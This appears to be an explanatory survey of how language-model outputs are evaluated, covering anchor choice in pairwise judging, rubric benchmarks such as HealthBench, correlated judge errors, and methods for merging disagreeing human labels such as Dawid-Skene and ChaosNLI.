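|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model and Llama 4 Maverick was one of the weakest. With Gemma as the anchor, about 5 of the 231 pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 21 when o3 was the anchor. The best anchors were also in the middle of the ranking for the other judges.

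A very strong anchor wastes comparisons. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts do nothing to distinguish the other models. If a share p of the models beats the anchor on a prompt, and there are no ties, the probability that two randomly chosen models get different results is about

2p(1 − p)

The chance that two randomly chosen models get different results against the anchor is 0.5 when half the models beat it, but only 0.18 when a tenth do. The actual judges could also declare a tie or mark a win as slight or clear, which gives more ways for two results to differ. Even so, results differed in only 45% of cases with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini.

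To detect that one model wins 55% of the prompts on which two models differ, an evaluator needs about 617 such prompts. Getting that many takes about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the anchor and about 1,370 with o3, and the benchmark has fewer than either.

Agreement with people depends on more than the anchor. The human ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses to their own questions. Even DeepSeek-V3's ranking from all pairs had an agreement of only 0.495 with the human ranking, and several anchors did better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that switching from the worst anchor to the best raised agreement with people by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while switching from the worst judge to the best, using all pairs, raised it by 0.18.

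One recommendation is to compare all pairs when there are only three models, and otherwise to choose an anchor, the model that all the others are compared against, from near the middle of the ranking. A trial with ten prompts was enough to identify the worst anchors. The middle shifts as models improve, so if a benchmark never changes its anchor, nearly every new model will eventually beat that anchor.

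### How an anchor brings back a single standard

An anchor restricts responses less than a reference answer does, because a response can beat the anchor without resembling it. But each system's score still depends on how its output compares with one particular response, and this can put two other responses in the wrong order.

Suppose a judge prefers whichever response is better on at least two of three qualities, with these scores:

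| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If A is the anchor that the others are compared against, C wins and B loses, so C ranks above B even though B beats C directly. The same reversal happens if B or C is the anchor. Each anchor produces a definite ranking, even though no response is best overall.

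Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges' preferences can form such cycles on single prompts, but expect most of them to average out over hundreds of prompts. That is reasonable if the cycles are unrelated, but averaging would not help if, for example, the anchor model were always terse and the judge kept rewarding the same kind of extra detail. Using several anchors is one way to check for this.

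### Rating answers to open-ended questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested judges on questions with many good answers. They used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 user queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones. About 58% of the open-ended queries asked for creative content.

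For 50 of the open-ended prompts, the researchers collected 25 human ratings of each of 15 responses per prompt, on a scale from 1 to 5 (18,750 ratings in total), and 25 judgements on each of 10 pairs of responses per prompt (12,500 in total). Most evaluation datasets have only a few ratings per item, too few to distinguish real disagreement from one careless rater. In this dataset, people often disagreed about which of two responses was better.

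Jiang and colleagues compared the average human scores with three kinds of automatic score. One kind used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The others came from judges and from reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. The table shows rank correlations with people's pairwise preferences, for all 500 pairs and for the 300 that the most raters called similar in quality.

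| Source of the score | All pairs | Most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity | 0.428 | 0.257 |
| Tülu 3 8B, reward model | 0.404 | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o as judge, overall quality | 0.239 | 0.179 |

Correlations also fell on pairs where raters disagreed. Llama's correlation dropped to 0.261 on the 300 most disputed pairs. Results for single-response ratings followed the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores are poorly calibrated for responses of similar quality and for responses people disagree about.

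### Why the lower correlations may mean little

Selecting similar responses narrows the range of human scores, which lowers their correlation with the judge's scores even if the judge is no worse on those responses. Similarly, height predicts success at basketball much better in the general population than among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

Suppose the automatic score follows the human score with an error of constant size, and the correlation over all items is r. If selection reduces the spread of the human scores to a fraction u of its original size, the new correlation is

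r′ = ur/√(1 − r² + u²r²)

As a rough check, suppose the human score differences follow a bell curve and the selection keeps the 60% closest to zero. Their spread then falls to about 46% of its original size, and correlations of 0.43, 0.40 and 0.24 would drop to about 0.21, 0.20 and 0.11 even if the judge's errors stayed the same. The reported correlations for the similar pairs are 0.26, 0.21 and 0.18, so the decline is no larger than the narrower range alone would produce under these assumptions. The pairs were actually selected by how many raters called the two responses similar, which probably narrows the range somewhat less.

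The main analysis does not correct for this effect. Jiang and colleagues got consistent results with other ways of selecting similar responses, but any method that picks responses with similar scores narrows the range of scores. For single responses, their method narrowed the range directly by removing those with unusually high or low human scores.

The comparison on disputed pairs has the same problem, because an even split gives an average preference near zero. The disagreement measure for pairs is

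disagreement = 1 − [max(n₁, n₂) + ½n₀]/25

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of raters who prefer each response and n₀ is the number who see no difference. A vote of 13 to 12 gives 0.48. If all 25 raters see no difference, the result is 0.50, the highest possible value, although everyone agrees. The disputed pairs and the similar pairs therefore probably overlap a lot.

Jiang and colleagues are also concerned that reward models give very different scores to responses that people rate about equally. A rank correlation can't show this, because it ignores the size of the differences. A judge that scores two equally good stories 7.1 and 7.2 has the same rank correlation as one that scores them 2 and 9. An evaluator could test for the problem more directly by measuring the gap between a judge's scores for responses with nearly equal human averages. They could also split the 25 raters into two random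 groups and correlate the groups' averages on the selected items. If that correlation were also low, the judge's low correlation would not be evidence of a fault in the judge.

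## Replacing the reference answer with written criteria

A judge without a reference answer applies a standard that others can't see. A rubric states the standard as a written list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. Rubrics suit questions with many good answers because a criterion such as "lists the warning signs that need urgent care" leaves the wording and most of the content open.

### How a rubric produces a score

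Experts write the criteria for a prompt and give each one points, with negative points for faults. A judge then marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is

score = (points for all criteria met)/(sum of the positive points)

Suppose a user says their lower back has hurt since they moved house a week ago, and asks what to do. The table shows an invented rubric and two replies.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
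|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Advises staying active instead of resting in bed | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests a painkiller and explains its risks | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Asks about other medical conditions | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends an immediate scan | −4 | Not met | Not met |

Each reply earns 7 of 14 points and scores 0.5, although the two have almost no content in common.

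The scores are equal even though reply B never says when to go to hospital, which may matter. *ClinConsensus* (2026) calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because points on one criterion make up for a miss on another. The Chinese medical benchmark it describes instead gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of its 30 criteria.

### HealthBench

The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% concern accuracy. The original grader, GPT-4.1, checks one criterion at a time.

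To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians mark whether responses met 34 criteria that many conversations share. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 grades. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of response and criterion, nearly all of which had only two graders. Their 77.5% agreement is not far above chance, because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time.

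OpenAI reported agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1. These figures are lower, probably because they give "met" and "not met" equal weight. On macro F1, which also weights the two equally, random marking would score about 0.50 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the newer model Gemma 4 31B scored 0.698 and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. So a model can replace a physician as grader with little loss of agreement, although physicians often disagree with one another.

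Borgohain and Mariathas also looked at why physicians disagree. Physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time on conversations that lacked information or were ambiguously worded. The rate was 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). Better-specified conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, though this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

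The choice of grader affects the scores. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for one conversation and stricter on those shared across conversations, so no single correction makes their scores comparable. With the small model GPT-4o mini as judge, Inspect Evals got 0.22 for GPT-3.5 Turbo (published score 0.16) and 0.51 for o3 (published score 0.60). The o3 run used only 250 conversations, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

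By 2026, HealthBench could no longer distinguish the best models well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as "approaching a noise ceiling" and recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations about clinicians' work. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 on HealthBench, up from 56.5 for GPT-5.5, and 64.7 on the newer test, up from 51.8. OpenAI adjusts both sets of scores for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench, a reply of 3,000 characters loses about six points compared with one of 2,000.

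### Where the single-answer assumption returns

Language models now write many rubrics, and *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists reference answers among the materials the models work from. A rubric written this way can end up as the reference answer split into separate criteria. If the reference recommends ibuprofen, the rubric may contain the criterion "recommends ibuprofen", and a reply that recommends another suitable drug loses the points.

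Experts' criteria can also be too narrow. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five models audit the 1,135 physician-written criteria in HealthBench Professional. A majority of the models judged 55.9% of the criteria misaligned or rigid, meaning that the criteria measured the wrong thing or required something the prompt did not ask for. Dixit and Hosseini also found that 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion that the prompt implied. These rates are rough because no physician checked them and the models agreed poorly on which criteria were at fault.

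A good answer earns no points if the rubric's writers didn't foresee it and so included no criteria for it. For example, a reply to the back-pain question might explain that such pain usually clears up within a few weeks and suggest a heat pack. That is reasonable advice, but it scores 0 under the rubric above.

Rubric writers can allow for alternatives with the phrase "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split each such criterion into several and divided its points among them. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points, but the ranking of the six models did not change. They recommend splitting because the original wording gives full marks for a partial answer. That makes sense if a good reply should cover every item, but if the items are three suitable painkillers, splitting penalises a reply for choosing one. Dixit and Hosseini accept that the rubric writers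 may have meant the wording as written, and leave the question to clinicians.

The weights can also hide a disagreement between experts. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent rationale for its weights. Suppose one doctor would give the warning signs 3 points and another would give them 7. Reply B wins 0.58 to 0.42 under the first doctor's weights, and reply A wins 0.56 to 0.44 under the second's. If they compromise on 5, the published result is a tie, even though neither doctor would have scored the replies equally.

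Physicians' replies do badly on these rubrics. On HealthBench, physicians working without AI scored 0.13, while OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.49. On HealthBench Professional, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 and OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The models' replies may be better in part, because the models know a great deal and write carefully. But other physicians would presumably accept many of the replies that scored near 0.13. A doctor who answers the main point in three sentences misses most of the criteria for completeness.

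### Errors that no criterion covers

An incomplete rubric also lets bad replies pass. Farrow and colleagues took o3's replies to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one medical error into each, without seeing the rubric or changing anything else. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. Twelve clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

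The most common result was a tie between the original and the faulty version. With each tie counted as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time, where 50% would be chance. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question, did barely better than chance. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers agreed that these errors were serious.

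A rubric works much better when a criterion names the fact in question. In a separate test with highly specific rubrics, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked particular facts. Among the hardest pairs of correct and false answers, the share with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. But nobody can write a criterion for every dose that a model might get wrong.

Checking each claim against web search results catches some errors that the rubric misses. On 380 pairs in which the original reply and a version with inserted errors received the same rubric score, this method flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original replies, and nobody has established how many of those claims were false. The rubric's misses are more serious when developers use its scores as training rewards, because the reward then doesn't penalize these errors.

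### Judges that repeat the same errors

A panel of judges can guard against one judge's mistakes if the others don't make the same ones. If three judges each get 20% of their verdicts wrong, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time when they are always wrong about the same items.

Real rubric judges are closer to the second case, as the errors they shared on HealthBench suggested. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three language-model judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted grade and writes no text. They graded 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion from seven benchmarks. Jev's 84 most confident errors were all on benchmarks that mostly use graded scales instead of yes or no. On those items, the language models gave the same wrong grade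 as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models or more reasoning made little difference.

The judges shared a bias when grading essays by learners of English. Human raters put 36.3% of their grades in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each put at most 4.2% there. A panel of these judges would also give far fewer high grades than the human raters. The raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case none of the judges had that information.

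However, an "error" here only means a departure from the average human rating. Where several people rated the item, they disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so some of these grades may be defensible. Agreement among the judges cannot identify which ones, because judges that share a bias would also agree. As *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* argues, identifying them requires grades from experts who work independently of the judges.

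### When written principles conflict

Some written standards are much broader than a rubric for one question. AI developers publish model specifications, which set out principles for how their models should behave with any request. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested what happens when such principles pull in different directions:

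1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. One user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. With variants that lean towards one value, this gave more than 410,000 scenarios.
2. Twelve models answered each request.
3. Claude 4 Opus placed every answer on a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The standard deviation across models measured how much they disagreed.
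4. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read OpenAI's full specification and graded answers from five OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

By majority vote of the graders, all five OpenAI models complied in 76.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and all five failed in 1.1%. In the scenarios where those models' answers differed most, all five complied in 17.9% and all five failed in 5.1%.

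Zhang and colleagues think the shared failures point to faults in the specification. In one case, a request could serve legitimate research or cause harm. Refusing it breaks the principle of assuming good intentions, and answering it breaks a safety rule. Their explanation is convincing for the cases they describe, but the percentages alone don't prove it, because requests that divide the models are probably also harder, and models from one developer may fail in the same way even when the rule is clear.

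The graders disagreed about compliance too. On 5,000 answers, Claude and o3 agreed 67.5% of the time, Claude and Gemini 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini 76.8%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic, while the other two each flagged about 36%.

In one example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 graded the answer as compliant because nothing in it was false. Claude graded it as a violation of the factual accuracy principle because it left out two well-established theories. The specification supports both readings, so the item is indeterminate. No humans graded the same answers, so it is unclear whether they would agree more than the models did.

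A specification can also be too loose to separate good answers from mediocre ones. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm. All the answers passed, although some suggested safer forms of protection and others offered no alternative.

### Criteria that outsiders can check

The main argument for rubrics is that they make the grading standard visible. *ExecRubrics* (2026) makes this argument, but also notes that graders interpret vague criteria inconsistently. Outsiders found most of the faults described above because they could read the criteria. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's specification because it was the only detailed public one at the time.

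Outsiders can also change a rubric they disagree with, which they can't do with a single overall grade for similarity to a reference answer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, then ran a second analysis without the criteria about seeking or referring to care. A reader who thinks HealthBench gives too much credit for sending people to the doctor can see how much those criteria affect the result. The doctor who would give the warning signs 7 points can change the weight and recalculate the scores, provided the benchmark publishes its grades for each criterion.

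## Making one gold label from people who disagree

Merging several people's ratings into a gold label hides how many of them gave another answer, and scoring against that label treats those people as mistaken. Some of them were careless or misinformed, but studies that collected dozens of ratings per item found that many disagreements reappear when new people rate the same items.

### From several ratings to one label

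The simplest method is majority vote, which keeps the option that most raters chose. For ratings on a scale, evaluators often take the average. In adjudication, an expert decides the label, or the raters discuss the item until they agree.

These methods can give very different labels. Suppose five people rate how offensive a comment is from 1 to 5, and their ratings are 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5. Majority vote gives 1, the average is 2.6, and an expert might decide on 5. Averaging works well when ratings scatter around one value, but here it gives a score near the middle that nobody chose.

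Majority vote also gives every rater the same weight, so two novices who misread a medical record outvote a specialist who reads it correctly. An evaluator would like to give better raters more weight, but they are hard to identify without already knowing the right answers.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate the right answers and the raters' reliability together. They applied it to patient records in which several doctors had taken the same patient's history.

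The model assumes that every item has one true label. Let πₖ be the share of items whose true label is k, and let θⱼ(k, y) be the probability that rater j answers y when the true label is k. The probability of the ratings y₁ to y_J that an item received is then

P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₖ πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × … × θ_J(k, y_J)

The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of this expression over all items. A program searches for the values that make the likelihood as large as possible:

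1. Start with the vote shares. If three of five raters chose "safe", the probability that the item is safe starts at 0.6.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate π and each rater's error rates.
3. Recompute the probability of each label k for each item, which is proportional to πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × … × θ_J(k, y_J).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The resulting label can differ from the majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which two mediocre raters choose one label and a more accurate rater chooses another that is four times as common. The model gives the second label a probability of 89%. Raters who click at random don't affect the result, because their answers are equally likely whatever the true label is.

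Researchers now also use the model to merge labels from language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it over majority vote when the language models make different kinds of errors. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to two language models and set its starting values from 400 human labels. Such outside information matters a great deal with only two raters, because when they disagree, their labels alone don't show which one is wrong.

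### Two raters who recognise a slur

Assuming one true label causes problems when some raters consistently see certain items differently. Suppose five people rate 100 comments as offensive or fine. All five call 40 comments offensive and another 40 fine. The other 20 contain a word that raters 4 and 5 know as a slur, as the Dutch rater did with "Cheesehead". They call these comments offensive, and the other three call them fine.

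The vote shares give each disputed comment a 60% probability of being fine. The expected number of fine comments is therefore 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, and the expected number of offensive ones is 48. Raters 4 and 5 seem to have called 12 of the 52 fine comments offensive, and the other three seem to have called 8 of the 48 offensive comments fine. For a disputed comment, step 3 then gives

fine: 0.52 × (12/52)² ≈ 0.0277

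offensive: 0.48 × (8/48)³ ≈ 0.0022

After dividing by the total, the probability that the comment is fine is 92.6%. The table shows how the estimates develop.

| Stage | Probability that a disputed comment is fine | Estimated rate at which raters 4 and 5 call fine comments offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 60% | 23% |
| After one round | 92.6% | 32% |
| After two rounds | 99.97% | 33% |

The model has turned a 3–2 vote into near certainty and made raters 4 and 5 look unreliable, without any new information. Either raters 4 and 5 wrongly flag a third of the fine comments, or the other three miss a third of the offensive ones. Both explanations fit the data, but the model gives more weight to the first, which has two unreliable raters rather than three. If the evaluator replaced rater 3 with someone who knew the word, the model would label the comments offensive with the same near certainty.

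The model goes wrong here because it also assumes that raters make errors independently once the true label is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. If raters 4 and 5 had each independently flagged a third of the 60 fine comments, they would have flagged about 7 of the same comments. They flagged 20 of the same comments and never differed. An evaluator who checks for more agreement than chance would produce can find a consistent minority before the model discounts it.

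### Disagreement that comes back with new raters

Much of the evidence for real disagreement comes from natural language inference, a task in which a rater reads one statement and decides whether a second statement is true, false or neither, given the first. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 people rate each of about 500 sentence pairs with a slider. They argued that if disagreement were only noise, the ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve around the true value.

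To test this, they held back ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one allowing a single bell curve and the other allowing several. For about 20% of the pairs, the flexible model showed a substantial second group of raters, and the extra curves generally improved its predictions of the held-back ratings. For example, people split over whether swatting something implies using force. Most pairs, however, had one consensus value.

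Finding two groups of ratings does not prove that both are reasonable, since many people can misread a sentence in the same way. The test also depends on the noise being bell-shaped, and a slider with fixed ends may distort that shape. But the second group was reproducible, so it was not just random carelessness.

Missing context did not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a separate experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters single words, sentences or paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain some of the increase.

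Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels per item for a dataset called ChaosNLI. They took about 3,100 items from two standard benchmarks, SNLI and MNLI, on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. The new majority differed from the old gold label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. For one item, raters judged whether a woman wearing headphones is listening to music. Three of the five original raters had said yes, but 93 of the 100 new ones said the text does not give enough information to tell.

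Small panels produce such reversals by chance. If 70% of people favour one of two answers, a panel of five that splits 3–2 will favour the less popular answer 30% of the time. Adding raters fixes this but doesn't remove the disagreement. The 100 raters split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding under a parachute is "falling to safety".

As a check, Nie and colleagues gave 200 items from each benchmark to another 100 people. The second panel's majority label matched the first panel's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. It matched the original five-person label on only 78% and 66%.

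The models of 2020 were right on about 90% of the items where people agreed most, but only about 50% of those where they agreed least. Many of the remaining errors on these benchmarks were therefore on items with a doubtful gold label, so small differences between the best models were weak evidence of which one understood language better.

More recent evidence comes from preference data, in which people choose the better of two chatbot responses. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an estimate that over 30% of the examples in two such datasets contain disagreement, and that error alone explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. It also notes that major public preference datasets still record either one person's choice or a merged label.

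### Chatbot safety and the choice of raters

If groups of people see an item differently, the majority label depends on whom the evaluator recruits. Suppose 40% of one group and 70% of another would call a reply unsafe. On average, 55% of a panel with equal numbers from both groups will call it unsafe, but only 46% of a panel with four-fifths from the first group will. The gold label therefore changes even though opinions within each group are the same.

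*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides ratings for studying such differences. In one part, 123 people in the United States, recruited to balance age and ethnic groups, rated the same 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Just over 60% of the remaining 104 raters' ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

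The groups differed in how much their members agreed. Latine raters agreed the most on a measure that corrects for chance agreement. When Aroyo and colleagues measured the share who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed the most and multiracial raters the least. The groups had only 13 to 25 members each. These figures measure agreement within each group and do not show which group found more of the conversations unsafe.

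The difference between experts and the public was larger. A trust-and-safety expert also rated each conversation, and a pool of five experts then verified the rating. This expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. The scoring rule makes this gap more surprising, because it counted a person's rating as unsafe if they answered "yes" to any of the detailed safety questions.

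The experts may have noticed risks that ordinary raters missed. But they also write the guidelines that raters follow, so they may have been applying company policy while the ordinary raters gave their own opinions. An evaluator who chooses between the two labels is partly choosing whether to measure agreement with the policy or with those opinions.

### One legal answer, worth 1, 7 or 8 points

Experts with the same training and instructions can also disagree sharply. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners graded 15 essay answers to a mock Thai bar exam. For each essay, they saw the same question, official grading rules and reference answer. They gave one essay 1, 7 and 8 points out of 10.

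The question was about a company director's authority to bind the company. The essay reached the right conclusion but did not cite the section of the code that creates the decisive exception. The grading rules give a correct answer 0 to 1 points if its reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if its reasoning is good, but they don't cover a correct answer that leaves out a decisive section. Of the three examiners, only the strict one treated the omission as fatal.

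The same gap in the rules affected two other essays, and the examiners split similarly on them. Over all 15 essays, the examiners' Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.36. Without those three essays it was 0.73. The sample is small, and all three disputed essays answered the same question. A practice round for the examiners to compare their standards might have exposed the gap, but the researchers deliberately left it out because benchmarks that rely on a single expert don't have one either.

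Merging the marks gives odd results. The average of 1, 7 and 8 is 5.3, which falls in the "acceptable" category that no examiner chose. The median is 7, which does not reflect the strict reading.

None of 26 language-model judges reproduced the strict reading on the disputed essays. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the judges converged on the majority view, and place 22 of them in or near the majority's range. That range is generous because it starts at 5, while the two lenient examiners gave these essays at least 6. On the essay that the examiners marked 1, 7 and 8, the three judges the researchers studied most closely gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5, nearer to the examiners' average than to either lenient mark.

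### What a split does to scores

If people split 60 to 40 on an item, no single label can agree with a randomly chosen rater more than 60% of the time. Yet a model that gives the majority label scores 100% on that item. Over a whole test of N items, the highest possible agreement with a random rater is

ceiling = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₖ pᵢₖ

where pᵢₖ is the share of people who give item i the label k.

Suppose a test has 70 items on which everyone agrees and 30 on which people split 60 to 40. The ceiling is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. The table compares two models and a typical person.

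| Who answers | Score against the majority label | Agreement with a random rater |
|---|---|---|
| Model that always gives the majority label | 100% | 88% |
| Model that gives the minority label on the 30 split items | 70% | 82% |
| Typical person | 88% | 86% |

The models are 30 points apart on the usual score but only 6 points apart in how often a person would agree with them. The majority model also scores 12 points higher than the typical person. Its only advantage is that it never gives a minority answer, but the gap could be mistaken for superhuman performance.

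These figures assume the evaluator knows the true majority. On an item that splits 60 to 40, a majority of five random raters will pick the less popular answer about 32% of the time. A model that always gave the most popular answer would match only about 68% of the gold labels on the split items, and its overall score would be about 90%.

The model that gives minority labels deserves full marks rather than 70% if those labels are reasonable, as Guerdan and colleagues argue for indeterminate items. But if the 40% who chose them misread the question, the majority label is the right standard. Keeping the vote shares as soft labels, or asking raters for response sets, would preserve the information needed to decide which case applies.

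### Separating mistakes from real disagreement

Raters make many mistakes. About 40% of the people who took Nie and colleagues' entry test for the inference task failed it, although it had only five questions, all easy. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) sensibly avoids classifying disagreement as either signal or noise in advance. Several methods can help an evaluator tell the two apart.

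To catch careless raters, Nie and colleagues mixed in items on which more than 95% of an earlier panel had agreed, and blocked anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 75%. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski instead removed 14 people who often disagreed with the other raters. The first method is fairer because a rater with unusual views can still pass the easy items, as raters 4 and 5 would in the slur example. But a rater who passes may still lack the knowledge to answer hard items.

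Having raters label the same items again separates momentary slips from stable views. If rater 4 flagged a third of the fine comments at random, they would flag only about 7 of the same 20 comments in a second round. If rater 4 recognises the slur, they would flag all 20 again. A stable answer can still be wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone without medical knowledge who twice marks a true claim about vitamin D as false.

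If annotators explain their labels in writing, an evaluator can check the explanations. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 items from ChaosNLI and wrote a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who wrote it. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

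In one item, a text said that a newspaper insert might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the question was whether it could cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that it can't, because the text says 5 or 6 cents, but later rejected that reasoning. The text gives only a lower limit, so the price could be higher.

Annotators stood by 88.6% of their explanations. Of the 878 different labels given to the items, 129 counted as errors. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed explanations that their writers had rejected. It rose to 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted, but some of that rise is automatic because this filter removes unpopular answers. Even after annotators had rejected their own mistakes, items still had an average of 1.5 labels each.

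With this method, an annotator may drop a reasonable minority view after reading three explanations for another answer, and a confident mistake stays in the data if the annotator who made it never notices it. The method is also slow, since each annotator spent about 41 hours on the 500 items. *EVADE* (2025) explores whether language models can write and check the explanations instead.

Chew and colleagues used the same data to estimate where disagreement comes from. Their model predicts whether an annotator will accept an explanation, allowing for hard items, strict judges and pairs of people who tend to see things the same way. On the model's scale, the standard deviation was 1.08 between judges, 0.97 between items and 0.48 between pairings. They conclude that stable differences between people explain the disagreement better than noise around a single shared truth.

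That conclusion rests on only four annotators, and the differences between judges were barely larger than those between items. A judge who rejects many explanations may just be strict. The pairings also include annotators judging their own explanations, so loyalty to their own answers could explain part of that effect. Chew and colleagues warn that two people can agree consistently because they share a bad shortcut, and that a stable disagreement can reflect a difference between experts and novices. They recommend collecting repeat ratings and background information about raters, which would help test these possibilities.

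An explanation often settles a factual dispute. Once raters 4 and 5 write that a word is a slur, the evaluator can look it up. The bar exam disagreement is harder to settle, because the examiners agreed that the essay had reached the right conclusion but disagreed about how much the missing section mattered. Further ratings could show how common each view is among examiners, but the Bar Council would have to decide which mark its rules require.

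## Testing a judge when several ratings are correct

Evaluators usually validate a judge by checking how often its ratings match the gold labels. When an item has more than one reasonable rating, a judge that accepts exactly the same answers as the human raters can score lower on this test than one that doesn't.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) trace much of the problem to forced choice, the usual rating format. Their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, builds on their 2024 framework for items with several correct responses. An earlier version was titled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025).

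### Votes and response sets

Suppose the question is whether a comment is toxic. Under forced choice, a rater must pick either "toxic" or "not toxic". If the evaluator instead asks for every reasonable option, the rater's response set can contain only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both.

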